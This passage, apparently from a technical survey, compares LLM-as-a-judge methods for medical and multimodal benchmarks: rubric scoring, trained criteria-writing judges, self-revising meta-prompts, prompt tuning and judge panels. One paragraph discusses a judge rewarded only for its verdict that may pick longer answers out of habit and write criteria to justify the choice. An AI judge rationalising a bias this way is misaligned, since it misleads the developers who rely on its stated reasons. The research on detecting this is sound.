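Flathers and colleagues had GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each grade 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations that concern mental health. The three judges ranked the models almost identically, although Gemini's scores averaged about 0.12 higher than Haiku's on a scale from 0 to 1. This agreement can't be attributed entirely to the criteria, because the experiment didn't include a run without them. The models' scores also ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.63 for Kimi K2.6, so many of the differences were easy to see.

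The main check on the judge used 60,896 grades from physicians. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 matched or exceeded the average physician's agreement in five of HealthBench's seven themes. But *Does the Citation Matter?* notes that all of those grades concern the 34 consensus criteria. They provide no direct evidence on the criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations, which make up most of the benchmark, though a concrete criterion about a dose may well be easier to check than a general one about clarity.

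### The weighted score, worked through

Few datasets have criteria written by experts, so Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write them for some 20,000 medical questions. For each question the model received a reference answer and wrote seven or eight criteria on average. It labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, where a pitfall is a common mistake. One of their scoring methods uses this formula:

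score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The weights are 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. A response earns a pitfall's weight by avoiding the mistake, so no weight is negative and the score lies between 0 and 1.

The table applies the formula to two invented responses to the bicarbonate question. Response A recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but leaves out the working and most of the patient's blood values. Response B recommends the full 780 mEq and adds a warning about correcting the acidity too fast.

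| Criterion | Category | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows the working, then the lower dose | Important | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
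| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Doesn't omit the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | | **5.3** | **3.6** | **2.9** |

Response A scores 3.6/5.3, or 0.68. Response B scores 2.9/5.3, or 0.55, even though it recommends more than five times the reference dose. The prompt that GPT-4o followed defines an essential criterion as one a response must meet to be valid. The criteria are good here, but the weighted sum penalizes Response B too little. Missing an essential criterion lowers its score by only 0.19, and it can regain most of that by interpreting the base deficit and quoting the blood values.

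Gunjal and colleagues also tried a second method, in which the judge is given all the criteria with their categories and returns one mark from 1 to 10. That judge can treat a dangerous dose as decisive, but it also decides how much weight each criterion gets, which the formula had fixed.

The score also depends heavily on how the pitfall item is worded. The published example begins "Does not mention the risks" and has a weight of −1, so it describes the mistake. The scoring method assumes the opposite wording, in which meeting the criterion is good. If a developer kept the published wording and gave it a weight of +0.9, response A would lose points for mentioning the risk and fall to 0.51.

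### Prompting a model to write the criteria

TICK, which Cook and colleagues published in 2024, is one of the simplest versions of this approach. *AutoChecklist* (2026), which reimplements TICK and other methods, describes a single model call that turns the request into yes-or-no questions. The judge then answers the questions for each response, and the score is the share answered "yes", with every question counting equally.

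*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) includes a prompt for writing checklists of this kind. The model must first analyse the instruction, then write precise questions that reuse the instruction's words where possible. For the sailors' bakery, the questions might be whether the response gives ten names, whether each would suit a bakery, and whether they fit owners who used to go to sea. If the questions have equal weight, a response with nine excellent names loses as many points as one with ten names unrelated to the sea. Some later methods address this. RocketEval, for example, reweights its yes-or-no items before computing a score, according to *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025).

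Since TICK writes its questions from the request alone, a developer can generate them once, read them, and use them for every model under test. But the checklist contains only what the model writing it can work out. A model that treats 780 mEq as a safe first dose may write that into the checklist, and if the same model is also the judge, nothing in the process will expose the error. A longer prompt can't supply a missing fact, but it may help with requirements the user left unstated. *RubricBench* (2026), which compares model-written criteria with human standards, includes a longer prompt that tells the model to look for implicit and negative constraints as well as explicit ones.

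OpenRubrics bases its criteria on existing preferences, which come from people or models. It starts with a request and at least two responses, one of which the dataset marks as better. A language model reads them and writes criteria that explain the preference. These include *hard rules*, which come from explicit requirements in the request, and *principles*, which are more general qualities such as sound reasoning or original expression. The checklist for the character sketch had three hard rules, including the paragraph limit, and five principles.

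The same model then judges the responses again using the new criteria. If its verdict contradicts the dataset's label, Liu and colleagues discard the criteria. This removes criteria that don't separate the responses, but it also lets through criteria that match a bias in the labels, such as criteria that reward length when the labels favour long answers. For two of the source datasets, on science and medicine, the labels came from scalar reward models, so the criteria for those questions describe what those models already scored highly.

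A new request has no labels to learn from, so OpenRubrics also fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write criteria from the request alone, and another to judge with them. Together the two averaged 70.1 on eight benchmarks, against 57.7 for the original Qwen3-8B when it wrote its own criteria and judged with them. Training changed both the writer and the judge, so the 12.4-point gain doesn't show how much the criteria improved.

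The trained pair took 131 seconds to judge 100 cases. Several judges that reason at length before deciding took 171 to 382 seconds, and the fastest judge in the comparison took 26. Storing the criteria would reduce the pair's time.

### Training the judge to write criteria

DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model from DeepSeek, writes its own criteria and then judges with them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* that GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed when it used criteria it had written itself, but improved when it used criteria that had already led to correct verdicts. They concluded that a model has to learn to write good criteria, so they trained DeepSeek-GRM from Google's Gemma-2-27B.

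The judge reads a request with one or more responses and produces a single text in three parts. It first writes principles for that request, based on both the request and the responses. It then critiques each response using those principles, and finally scores each one from 1 to 10.

Training has two stages:

1. *Fine-tuning on good attempts.* A model judges each training case several times. The researchers discard attempts that reach the wrong verdict, and drop cases that the model gets right every time because they are too easy. For some cases they also tell the model which response is best, so that it can produce a correct attempt to learn from. The judge then learns to imitate the attempts that remain.
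2. *Reinforcement learning.* The judge writes new principles, critiques and scores. When there are several responses, it receives a reward of +1 if the best one gets the highest score and −1 if it doesn't. Nobody grades the principles themselves. A principle becomes more likely if texts that contain it tend to end in correct verdicts.

In use, the judge can score the same case many times, writing different principles each time, and a program adds up the scores. If three passes give one response 7, 6 and 8 and the other 7, 8 and 5, the first pass alone is a tie, but the totals are 21 and 20. Liu and colleagues also trained a second, scalar model to predict which passes are sound, so that the program can discard the worst half before adding the scores.

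The table shows average accuracy over four test sets for judges that all started from Gemma-2-27B.

| Judge | Average |
|---|---|
| Ordinary LLM judge | 67.8 |
| Scalar reward model | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM without principles | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one pass | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 passes | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 passes | 72.8 |

Writing principles adds 2.4 points in this comparison. Another 31 passes add 1.1 points, and discarding the weaker half adds 1.8 more. These gains are real but take a lot of compute, and GPT-4o scored 71.3 without any of this training.

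The results also differ widely between kinds of question, which the averages don't show. On questions with checkable answers, the scalar reward model scored 66.7 and DeepSeek-GRM only 59.8 in one pass. On RMB, another of the benchmarks, DeepSeek-GRM scored 69.0 and the scalar model 57.9. Tailored principles apparently don't make up for a judge's failure to notice a wrong answer.

A judge rewarded only for its final verdict could also pick the longer response out of habit and then write criteria that favour it. When the longer response is the right one, the judge gets its full reward and learns to do the same again. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, using a judge that writes criteria, gives a verdict on each one, and then picks a winner. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the choice of winner, the judge's final accuracy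 rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but the accuracy of its verdicts on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

Their own judge, STEP-GRM, is trained with two extra sources of feedback. A separate small model is given the two responses and one criterion at a time, but not the judge's final choice, and the judge is rewarded for matching its verdict. Training also steers the judge towards criteria like those in a reference rubric. With both additions, accuracy on individual criteria reached 65.8% and final accuracy 76.7%. A language model prepared the reference verdicts from people's written feedback, so these figures depend on how accurately it interpreted that feedback.

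STEP-GRM and DeepSeek-GRM differ in size and training data, so their scores are only roughly comparable. On RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter STEP-GRM scored 87.2. DeepSeek-GRM, more than three times as large, scored 86.0 in one pass and 90.4 with the best 16 of 32 passes. The more important improvement is probably in the reasons the judge gives. A developer who reads a judge's criteria to find out why a response lost needs them to reflect the actual basis for the decision, but even STEP-GRM gets about a third of its individual verdicts wrong.

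### Selecting criteria from a pool

Health-SCORE is a compromise between a fixed list and new criteria for every request. Many of HealthBench's criteria are versions of the same idea. One may forbid inventing a laboratory result and another inventing a symptom, but both require the reply to stick to the evidence.

Yang and colleagues took the criteria from HealthBench's health-data theme, which covers jobs such as writing up clinical notes, and used a program to group those with similar meanings. Experts then corrected the groups and removed outliers, which left 29 reusable criteria. Two experts checked 500 of the assignments, a tenth of the total, and found 95% correct. The kappa between the two experts was 0.9.

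For each new request, a language model rates the relevance of every criterion from 1 to 5, and the system keeps those rated above a threshold. It keeps 11.5 criteria on average. The judge then checks the response against each one. Each positive criterion the response meets counts as +1, each negative one it meets counts as −1, and the score is the average. All the selected criteria have equal weight, so the system doesn't use the physicians' points.

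A general criterion can catch a specific fault. In one example, a user gave notes about a child's ear infection and asked for them in a standard clinical format. Before training with Health-SCORE, the model Qwen3-32B added signs, such as a bulging eardrum, that were not in the notes. The people who wrote the criterion against inventing clinical information had never seen this request, but the criterion covers the error exactly.

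Health-SCORE works less well for the bicarbonate question. Its pool has criteria about following current guidelines and giving safe advice, but none that mentions 150 mEq. Selecting criteria can direct the judge's attention to dosage, but the judge still has to know the correct dose. In this respect Health-SCORE is closer to the fixed prompt than to HealthBench.

Selection matters because some criteria in the pool would do harm if applied to every request. One requires the answer to "provide a combination therapy", which is right for some patients and wrong for many others. The selector agreed with the physicians' choice of criteria 83% of the time. If that figure counts each of the 29 decisions separately, the selector disagrees with the physicians on about five criteria per request. Even so, selecting criteria works much better than using the whole pool, at least for writing answers. GPT-5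 scored 0.597 on the health-data conversations with the relevant criteria in its prompt, and 0.486 with all 29.

### Labour, cost and who decides

The table compares the four approaches on the earlier test, in which a developer judges 20 models on 500 requests. A fixed prompt that gives each response one score would need 10,000 model calls. The figures assume ten human-written criteria per request, each checked in a separate call, and a TICK checklist that the judge answers in one call. They leave out training.

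| Approach | Human work | Model calls | Who decides what counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write criteria (HealthBench) | 262 physicians over 11 months, for 5,000 conversations | 100,000 | The physicians, including the weights |
| A prompted model writes them (TICK) | One prompt | 10,500 | The writing model |
| A trained judge writes them (DeepSeek-GRM) | Labelled preferences for training | 10,000, or 320,000 with 32 passes | The judge, shaped by the labels |
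| A model selects them (Health-SCORE) | Two experts over several weeks | 129,500 | The experts who built the pool, then the selecting model |

The figures for human work understate what Health-SCORE requires. Yang and colleagues contrast their two experts with HealthBench's 262 physicians, but the two experts were sorting criteria that the physicians had already written. A hospital that wanted a similar pool for a field with no equivalent of HealthBench would also have to pay for the original criteria, though perhaps for fewer of them. Once the pool exists, it does save work, because applying it to another thousand requests requires no new writing.

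Most of the model calls come from checking criteria one at a time, not from writing them. A developer could cut HealthBench's 100,000 calls to 10,000 by checking all ten of a conversation's criteria in one call. But one general impression might then influence all of the judge's answers, as Feuer and colleagues' results suggest.

Human labour is the main limit on the first approach. GPT-4o wrote more than 150,000 criteria for Gunjal and colleagues, about three times as many as HealthBench's physicians wrote, though it had reference answers to work from. Most requests will never have criteria written by a physician, so the practical choice is usually between a model's criteria and none.

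Physicians' criteria and TICK's checklists can both be finished before the test begins, so anyone can inspect and correct them. DeepSeek-GRM generates its principles only after it receives the responses, so a developer who disagrees with a principle finds out after it has affected the score.

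## The case for judges that learn from earlier cases

Writing criteria for each case addresses only one of the two complaints Jwa and colleagues made about fixed prompts. The judge still learns nothing from one case that it can use on the next. By contrast, human graders who reach the tenth answer are looking for faults they hadn't thought of when they read the first, and some go back and change their earlier marks.

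### How people revise their criteria

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine professionals who build software with language models as they set up an automatic evaluation. GPT-3.5 Turbo had listed up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each of 100 tweets. The participants chose criteria for a good list and marked a sample of the lists as good or bad. A program then used their marks to choose among automatic checks.

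While grading, five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion when they came across a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, had required every item on a list to be a proper noun, but after reading more lists, they wanted to require it only of most items. Another participant couldn't decide whether the model should list Nike when it appeared in the tweet only as the hashtag "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift* and conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before grading some outputs.

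The study was small, and each participant had at most 40 minutes with the tool. It also doesn't show that the later criteria were better. Someone who notices the hashtag problem has learned something about what they want, but a person who relaxes "all" to "most" because the model keeps failing may just have got used to the failure.

The parallel with LLM judges is imperfect in two other ways. First, Shankar and colleagues compare their participants to teachers, who often revise a rubric as they mark and may then regrade the essays they have already read. A judge that revises its criteria and never goes back is unfair to the earlier cases. Second, the participants set the standard themselves, so when their criteria changed, the right verdict changed too. An LLM judge usually has to match someone else's standard, so revising its criteria is useful only if the new ones are closer to that standard.

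### Learning While Evaluating, step by step

Jwa and colleagues call their method Learning While Evaluating. It keeps a meta-prompt, a standing set of instructions from which the model writes an evaluation prompt for each case. The first version is only a few lines long. It asks for criteria and steps specific to the case, and for a verdict of A or B. The same model then does everything:

1. *Write.* The model reads the meta-prompt and the case, and writes an evaluation prompt.
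2. *Judge.* It follows that prompt and picks the better response.
3. *Criticise.* It reviews its own decision, gives it a mark from 1 to 5, states whether it is confident, and writes tips for future prompts. It has no answer key.
4. *Revise.* After every four cases, it rewrites the meta-prompt using the tips from all four. When the meta-prompt grows beyond 10,000 characters, the model condenses it to about half.

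Four cases therefore take 13 calls, compared with four for a fixed prompt. Revising after every case took more calls and wasn't clearly more accurate. Revising after every eight cases lowered accuracy, which Jwa and colleagues attribute to the amount of text the model had to process at once.

The selective version applies these steps only to pairs where the judge seems unsure. To find those pairs without labels, it first judges every pair with the fixed prompt in both orders. If the same response wins both times, that verdict stands. If the winner changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, and the pair goes through the four steps.

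One pair of responses shows what the judge can learn. Both describe a photograph of five friends in a living room in nearly the same words, but response A mentions food on the table, which isn't in the photograph. With the fixed prompt, GPT-4.1 chose A because the food made the description "slightly more detailed". By this point the learned meta-prompt contained tips such as having the judge restate the visible evidence first and penalise even small inventions. With a prompt written from it, GPT-4.1 listed the laptops, the cups and a candle, found no food, and chose B.

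The prompt that corrected the mistake is supposed to be specific to this case, but it is mostly generic. Its heading is "Evaluation Prompt Template", and its criteria (accuracy, consistency, relevance, evidence and clarity) would suit almost any photograph. It doesn't mention the friends, the table or the food, probably because the meta-prompt had come to include an instruction not to refer to the example's contents. That instruction contradicts the meta-prompt's requirement for tailored criteria. In this instance the judge had learned a better general prompt for describing pictures, which a developer could have copied and used unchanged for every case.

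### Results on two benchmarks

Jwa and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on all 1,247 pairs of VL-RewardBench and on 1,000 pairs from Multimodal RewardBench. In both, the judge sees an image, a question and two written answers, one of which the benchmark marks as better. The fixed prompt was the text-only MT-Bench prompt without ties. Two of the alternatives use the same prompt with more computation, either by asking for step-by-step reasoning or by taking the majority of five verdicts. The other three need more explanation:

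- *TextGrad*, the method that Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *TextGrad*, improves a prompt on labelled examples before the test and then keeps it fixed.
- *Dynamic Cheatsheet* keeps written notes, updates them after every case, and consults similar earlier cases. It doesn't write a new evaluation prompt.
- *Case-specific prompts without learning* come from the first version of the meta-prompt, which never changes. Comparing them with full learning shows what the revisions add.

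The table gives results on VL-RewardBench. Confident errors are again the pairs the judge gets wrong in both orders. Cost is the amount of text the model reads and writes, as a multiple of the fixed prompt's, averaged over both benchmarks. The two learning methods' scores are averages over three runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Order consistency | Pair accuracy | Confident errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
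| Fixed prompt | 62.9% | 80.1% | 52.9% | 27.2% | 1.0 |
| Fixed, step-by-step reasoning | 65.1% | 80.8% | 55.3% | 25.5% | 1.2 |
| Fixed, majority of five | 62.7% | 81.0% | 53.7% | 27.3% | 5.0 |
| TextGrad | 73.0% | 74.9% | 61.5% | 13.4% | 4.4 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 69.8% | 86.8% | 62.9% | 23.9% | 12.9 |
| Case-specific, no learning | 66.1% | 72.7% | 52.9% | 19.8% | 2.5 |
| Full learning | 74.5% | 80.5% | 64.6% | 15.9% | 10.9 |
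| Selective learning | 67.6% | 94.0% | 64.8% | 29.2% | 3.9 |

The best evidence here for learning from earlier cases comes from comparing case-specific prompts with and without it. Revising the meta-prompt raised pair accuracy from 52.9% to 64.6%, a gain of about 146 pairs. Without the revisions, case-specific prompts were no more accurate than the fixed prompt. They reduced confident errors by 7.4 points, but the judge's verdicts on those pairs wavered instead of becoming correct.

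Full and selective learning have almost the same pair accuracy but leave different errors. With the fixed prompt, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on 248 pairs when the order was swapped and was wrong in both orders on 340. Selective learning reconsiders only the 248. On average, it got about 149 of them right in both orders, still gave split verdicts on 75, and got the other 24 wrong in both orders. The original 340 errors remained because the method accepts any verdict that stays the same after a swap. Full learning judges every pair again, and it reduced the number wrong in both orders to about 198.

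Accuracy measures how reliable a single verdict in a random order is, and full learning leads selective learning on it by 74.5% to 67.6%. Jwa and colleagues still prefer the selective version, partly because they think its high pair accuracy makes such a verdict more reliable. Selective learning mostly makes the judge more consistent between orders, raising pair accuracy by 11.9 points over the fixed prompt but accuracy by only 4.7.

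Its cost is reasonable, though. Judging every pair in both orders with the fixed prompt accounts for 2.0 of the 3.9 units, so a developer who already does that, as in Arena-Hard, would add only 1.9.

### The second benchmark

The results on Multimodal RewardBench are less favourable to full learning.

| Method | Accuracy | Order consistency | Pair accuracy | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
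| Fixed prompt | 80.8% | 86.3% | 74.7% | 11.6% |
| Fixed, step-by-step reasoning | 80.8% | 87.4% | 74.9% | 12.5% |
| Fixed, majority of five | 82.8% | 89.1% | 76.9% | 12.2% |
| TextGrad | 82.1% | 83.6% | 74.1% | 9.5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 81.1% | 90.1% | 76.4% | 13.7% |
| Case-specific, no learning | 81.5% | 86.5% | 74.2% | 12.3% |
| Full learning | 79.9% | 84.6% | 72.7% | 11.9% |
| Selective learning | 83.6% | 94.7% | 80.8% | 13.9% |

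Full learning did worse than the fixed prompt on every measure, at nearly eleven times the cost. The gap in pair accuracy is only 20 pairs in 1,000 and may be due to chance, but the large gain seen on VL-RewardBench did not appear here.

A breakdown by Jwa and colleagues suggests why. It covers the pairs on which the fixed prompt had given the same verdict in both orders. On VL-RewardBench, full learning raised the number of correct verdicts on these pairs from 659 to 733 out of 999. On Multimodal RewardBench, it lowered the number from 746 to 730 out of 863. The fixed prompt had been wrong on about a third of these pairs in the first benchmark but only 14% in the second, so full learning had fewer errors to correct in the second and more correct verdicts to overturn.

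Selective learning left those good verdicts unchanged and had the best accuracy and pair accuracy on this benchmark, but its confident errors rose from 11.6% to 13.9%. Some of its gain may come from judging the difficult pairs more than once. Taking the majority of five fixed-prompt verdicts, with no learning, came within a point of it on accuracy but was four points behind on pair accuracy.

Jwa and colleagues find that full learning beats the fixed prompt by more as the share of wavering pairs grows, and they offer this as further evidence that selective learning picks the right cases. For pair accuracy, the growing gap largely follows from the definitions. The fixed prompt, by definition, gets no wavering pair right in both orders, so its score must fall to zero as the share approaches 100%. Accuracy on the wavering pairs alone is a more useful comparison. The fixed prompt is right half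 the time on these pairs, again by definition, while selective learning was right on 189 of 248 (76%) in one run on VL-RewardBench. Case-specific prompts without learning fell between the two, so tailoring and learning both seem to help on such pairs.

The choice between the two versions depends on how often the judge is confidently wrong with the fixed prompt. Full learning has more to offer when such errors are common, as on VL-RewardBench, but the risk is hard to justify when they are rare. A developer needs some labelled cases to find out which situation applies, yet the method's main attraction was that it didn't need labels.

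### The order of the cases

A judge that learns from earlier cases applies a different standard to the last case than to the first. To see how much the order matters, Jwa and colleagues ran each version on the cases in three random orders. On VL-RewardBench, full learning had a pair accuracy of 65.0%, 61.0% and 67.7%. Selective learning varied much less, with 65.3%, 64.9% and 64.2%. On Multimodal RewardBench, full learning scored 72.7% in all three orders.

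Jwa and colleagues consider these results robust, which seems fair for selective learning with GPT-4.1. The full learning results are harder to call robust because they varied by nearly seven points, which could exceed a real difference between two models tested separately. Individual verdicts can also change while the average stays steady, as Yorke's reruns of a fixed prompt showed.

A simple remedy would be for the judge to learn from one set of cases, stop revising its meta-prompt, and then judge every case again with the final version. This would require another pass, but every case would be judged under the same instructions. The judge may not need many cases to learn from. Jwa and colleagues found that once the meta-prompt reached a certain length, further additions were mostly redundant and brought little improvement.

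### Learning without an answer key

The more basic problem is that the judge checks its own verdicts. If it mistakes an unsafe dose for a safe one, it will probably approve that verdict, and any tip it draws from the case may reinforce the mistake.

The selective version has the same problem. It identifies the pairs where the judge's verdict changed when the answers were swapped, but to save space it sends only one of the two verdicts to the criticism step. The model therefore reviews a decision without seeing that it had also reached the opposite one, and could easily find nothing wrong.

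Self-criticism probably helps because the useful tips are about procedure. "Check each claim against the picture" is good advice whether or not the verdict that prompted it was correct. It also makes the judge use an ability it already had, since GPT-4.1 could detect that there was no food on the table as soon as it checked the picture. Self-criticism is much less likely to supply a medical fact that the model lacks.

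The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that most judges with a memory use it only within a single evaluation, so they don't carry what they learn into later ones. One exception, FACT-AUDIT, collects cases with poor results and uses them to revise its test categories. The survey also describes an early judge with a memory. Tests suggested that the memory had limited benefit and could pass errors on to later steps.

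### Other models as the judge

With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger judge on these benchmarks, selective learning raised pair accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 69.6% to 74.4%, but accuracy rose only from 75.4% to 76.8%, and confident errors rose from 19.2% to 21.1%. On Multimodal RewardBench, accuracy rose by less than a percentage point. Gemini gave inconsistent verdicts less often than GPT-4.1, so the method had less to correct. The same may be true of the models that have since replaced both.

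Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved far more, from 47.3% to 70.3% accuracy on VL-RewardBench and from 54.0% to 82.3% on Multimodal RewardBench. Jwa and colleagues attribute this to the number of pairs on which its judgments were inconsistent. These pairs made up over half of each test set and pushed the cost up to 15.2 times that of the fixed prompt.

Some of Claude's improvement probably came from giving verdicts that the scoring program could read. Badly formatted replies seem to have lowered its accuracy with the fixed prompt. After selective learning, its accuracy on both benchmarks is within a point of what its order consistency and pair accuracy imply.

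The method failed on Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Instruct, a large open model from Alibaba. Qwen judged competently with the fixed prompt, but it often failed to write a valid evaluation prompt once the revisions to the meta-prompt began. Evidently, a model can be a competent judge without being able to reliably write instructions for judging.

### Tuning one prompt on labelled cases

A developer who has some labelled cases can use them before the test instead. TextGrad does this with written criticism. A judge first applies the current prompt to a few labelled cases. A language model then explains what was wrong with the results, a second call turns that explanation into advice on the prompt, and a third rewrites the prompt accordingly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compare the advice to a gradient, the quantity that shows how to adjust a neural network's weights. In one of their examples, a rewritten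 prompt raised a model's accuracy on a reasoning task from 77.8% to 91.9%.

For VL-RewardBench, Jwa and colleagues gave TextGrad ten labelled pairs to learn from and ten more to choose the best version of the prompt. With only ten pairs, one verdict changes a version's score by ten points, so the choice was partly luck. Even so, the chosen prompt reached 73.0% accuracy on the remaining pairs. It gained about 10 points over the original prompt, compared with 11.6 for full learning. TextGrad cost less than half as much, and some of that cost is one-off. It also had the fewest confident errors on both benchmarks.

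This result counts against the criticism that fixed prompts are too rigid, because TextGrad's prompt is as fixed as the MT-Bench prompt. The judge seems to have struggled on VL-RewardBench mainly because the original prompt was badly suited to images. However, the tuned prompt had lower order consistency than the original on both benchmarks, and slightly lower pair accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench.

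Other work on tuning judges' prompts is broadly encouraging but uneven. An early example, *Multi-Agent LLM Judge* (Cao, Driouich and colleagues, 2025), had GPT-4 rewrite a GPT-3.5 judge's prompt after trying it on three examples, one from each of three question sets. *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on AI-generated images that people had rated. With the original prompt, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B correctly classified 67% of images as safe or unsafe. Tuning the prompt with TextGrad raised this to 81%, and the paper's own method raised it to 82%.

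To improve a judge's prompt, a model should see many of the judge's mistakes at once, but models reason poorly over more than a handful of images. Pan and colleagues therefore replace each image with a written description. They also tune the instructions for writing the descriptions, so that these include whatever matters for the judgement.

Tuning can also make a judge worse. When Llama 4 Scout rated how natural images looked on a seven-point scale, it matched the human rating 21% of the time with the original prompt and 8% with a prompt from one rival method. OPRO, another rival, helped the same judge find unsafe images nearly as well as the new method did, but slightly lowered the judge's score on whether images matched their captions.

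### When the cases change

A judge prompt tuned on past cases may not suit later ones. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) studied this with 500-turn streams of customer-service conversations that people had scored from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Their system updated the judge's prompt up to six times per stream, using only the conversations and human scores seen so far. After the 214th turn, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high and low scores.

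One method has a stronger model write twelve new scoring rubrics, tests them alongside the current prompt, and keeps the best. On streams that began with low scores and then shifted to higher ones, a mid-sized version of this method cut a GPT-5.4-nano judge's average error by 58% before the shift, compared with a fixed prompt. Just after the shift, its error was 12% higher than the fixed prompt's, but by the end of the stream it was 25% lower.

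All twelve set-ups that Kleinkop and colleagues tested lost some of their advantage over the fixed prompt just after the change. All were ahead of it by the end, though most didn't regain their earlier lead. The most likely reason is that their prompts had become too specialised to the earlier conversations, though the experiment doesn't prove this. A general, untuned prompt does worse on familiar cases but needs less correction after a change.

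Updating the prompt as soon as recent errors rose worked better than updating it on a schedule. For the rubric-writing method, this lowered the average error over the whole stream from 0.53 to 0.47 points but required more updates. No method was best for both judges tested.

These results also overstate how well the system would work in real use, because it received an accurate human score for every conversation straight away. A developer with that many human scores would hardly need the judge. Real feedback is sparse and late, and people disagree. If the people who supply the scores change their minds about what they want, a problem known as criteria drift, the judge will learn an outdated standard from their older scores.

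### Choosing the judges for each case

A system can also learn from labelled cases which judges to trust. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Jury-on-Demand, which chooses a different panel of judges for each case without changing their prompts.

The system has ten language models to choose from. For every model and every quality to be judged, Li and colleagues trained a small statistical predictor on cases that people had already scored. The predictor looks at features of the text, such as its length, readability and topic, and estimates how likely the judge is to come close to the human score. For a new case, the system picks the judges with the highest estimates and averages their scores, giving more weight to the more reliable ones:

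final score = (r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + … + r_K s_K) / (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K)

Here s is a judge's score, r is its estimated reliability on this case, and K is the number of judges on the panel. Suppose three judges with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 give an answer scores of 3, 2 and 1. The plain average is 2.0, and the weighted score is (2.7 + 1.2 + 0.5)/2.0 = 2.2.

The predictors detect real differences between judges. When judges had to decide whether an answer's source documents supported it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as two other judges on short answers but much worse on long ones, because it gave full marks to too many unsupported answers. The system chose it less often for long answers.

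On that task, the panel's scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.68 with the human scores. Kendall's tau measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The best single judge reached 0.63, and a plain average of all ten reached 0.58. A weighted average of all ten, with weights learned once and used for every case, reached 0.65. So 0.07 of the 0.10 improvement over the plain average came from learning which judges to trust in general, and the other 0.03 came from choosing judges case by case.

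The choice of judges mattered more on some question sets than on others. On one set of long-form questions, where judges rated how complete the answers were, Jury-on-Demand scored 0.54, the best single judge scored 0.42, and none of the four panels with fixed membership or weights scored above 0.38. On a set of questions about research papers, Jury-on-Demand led the best single judge by only 0.01, well within the variation between runs.

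Like TextGrad, Jury-on-Demand learns before it is used, so it treats each new case the same way regardless of how many came before it or in what order. But it needs human scores to train on, and when Li and colleagues tested it on subjects missing from the training data, only some of what it had learned carried over.

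## How much the right criteria help, and whether models can write them

In Jwa and colleagues' tests, case-specific prompts raised pair accuracy only when the judge also revised its instructions from case to case. The criteria GPT-4.1 wrote may have been bad, so this doesn't show that criteria written for each case are useless. A better test keeps the judge the same and changes who writes the criteria. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues built *RubricBench* (March 2026) to run that test.

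### The same judge with different criteria

RubricBench has 1,147 pairs of responses from three existing preference datasets, covering chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following, and safety. The researchers kept a pair only if it was difficult in at least one of three ways: the request had several requirements, some unstated; the worse response looked better, for example because it was at least 1.5 times as long; or the reasoning contained mistakes that weren't apparent from the final answer.

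Two annotators separately wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most lists have four to six criteria. The annotators hadn't seen the responses, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the better one. They included requirements the user hadn't stated, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

Zhang and colleagues then ran each judge in three ways. With no criteria, the judge followed a fixed prompt close to the MT-Bench text, but with an instruction to consider "as many factors as possible" in place of the list of six qualities. With its own criteria, it wrote a checklist from the request alone, using a prompt modelled on OpenRubrics, and checked both responses against that checklist. With human criteria, it checked both responses against the annotators' list.

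| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria | Gain from own | Further gain from human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 3.1 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 2.4 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 1.6 | 27.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 4.4 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 3.1 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 6.5 | 26.7 |
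| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 19.0 | 27.1 |

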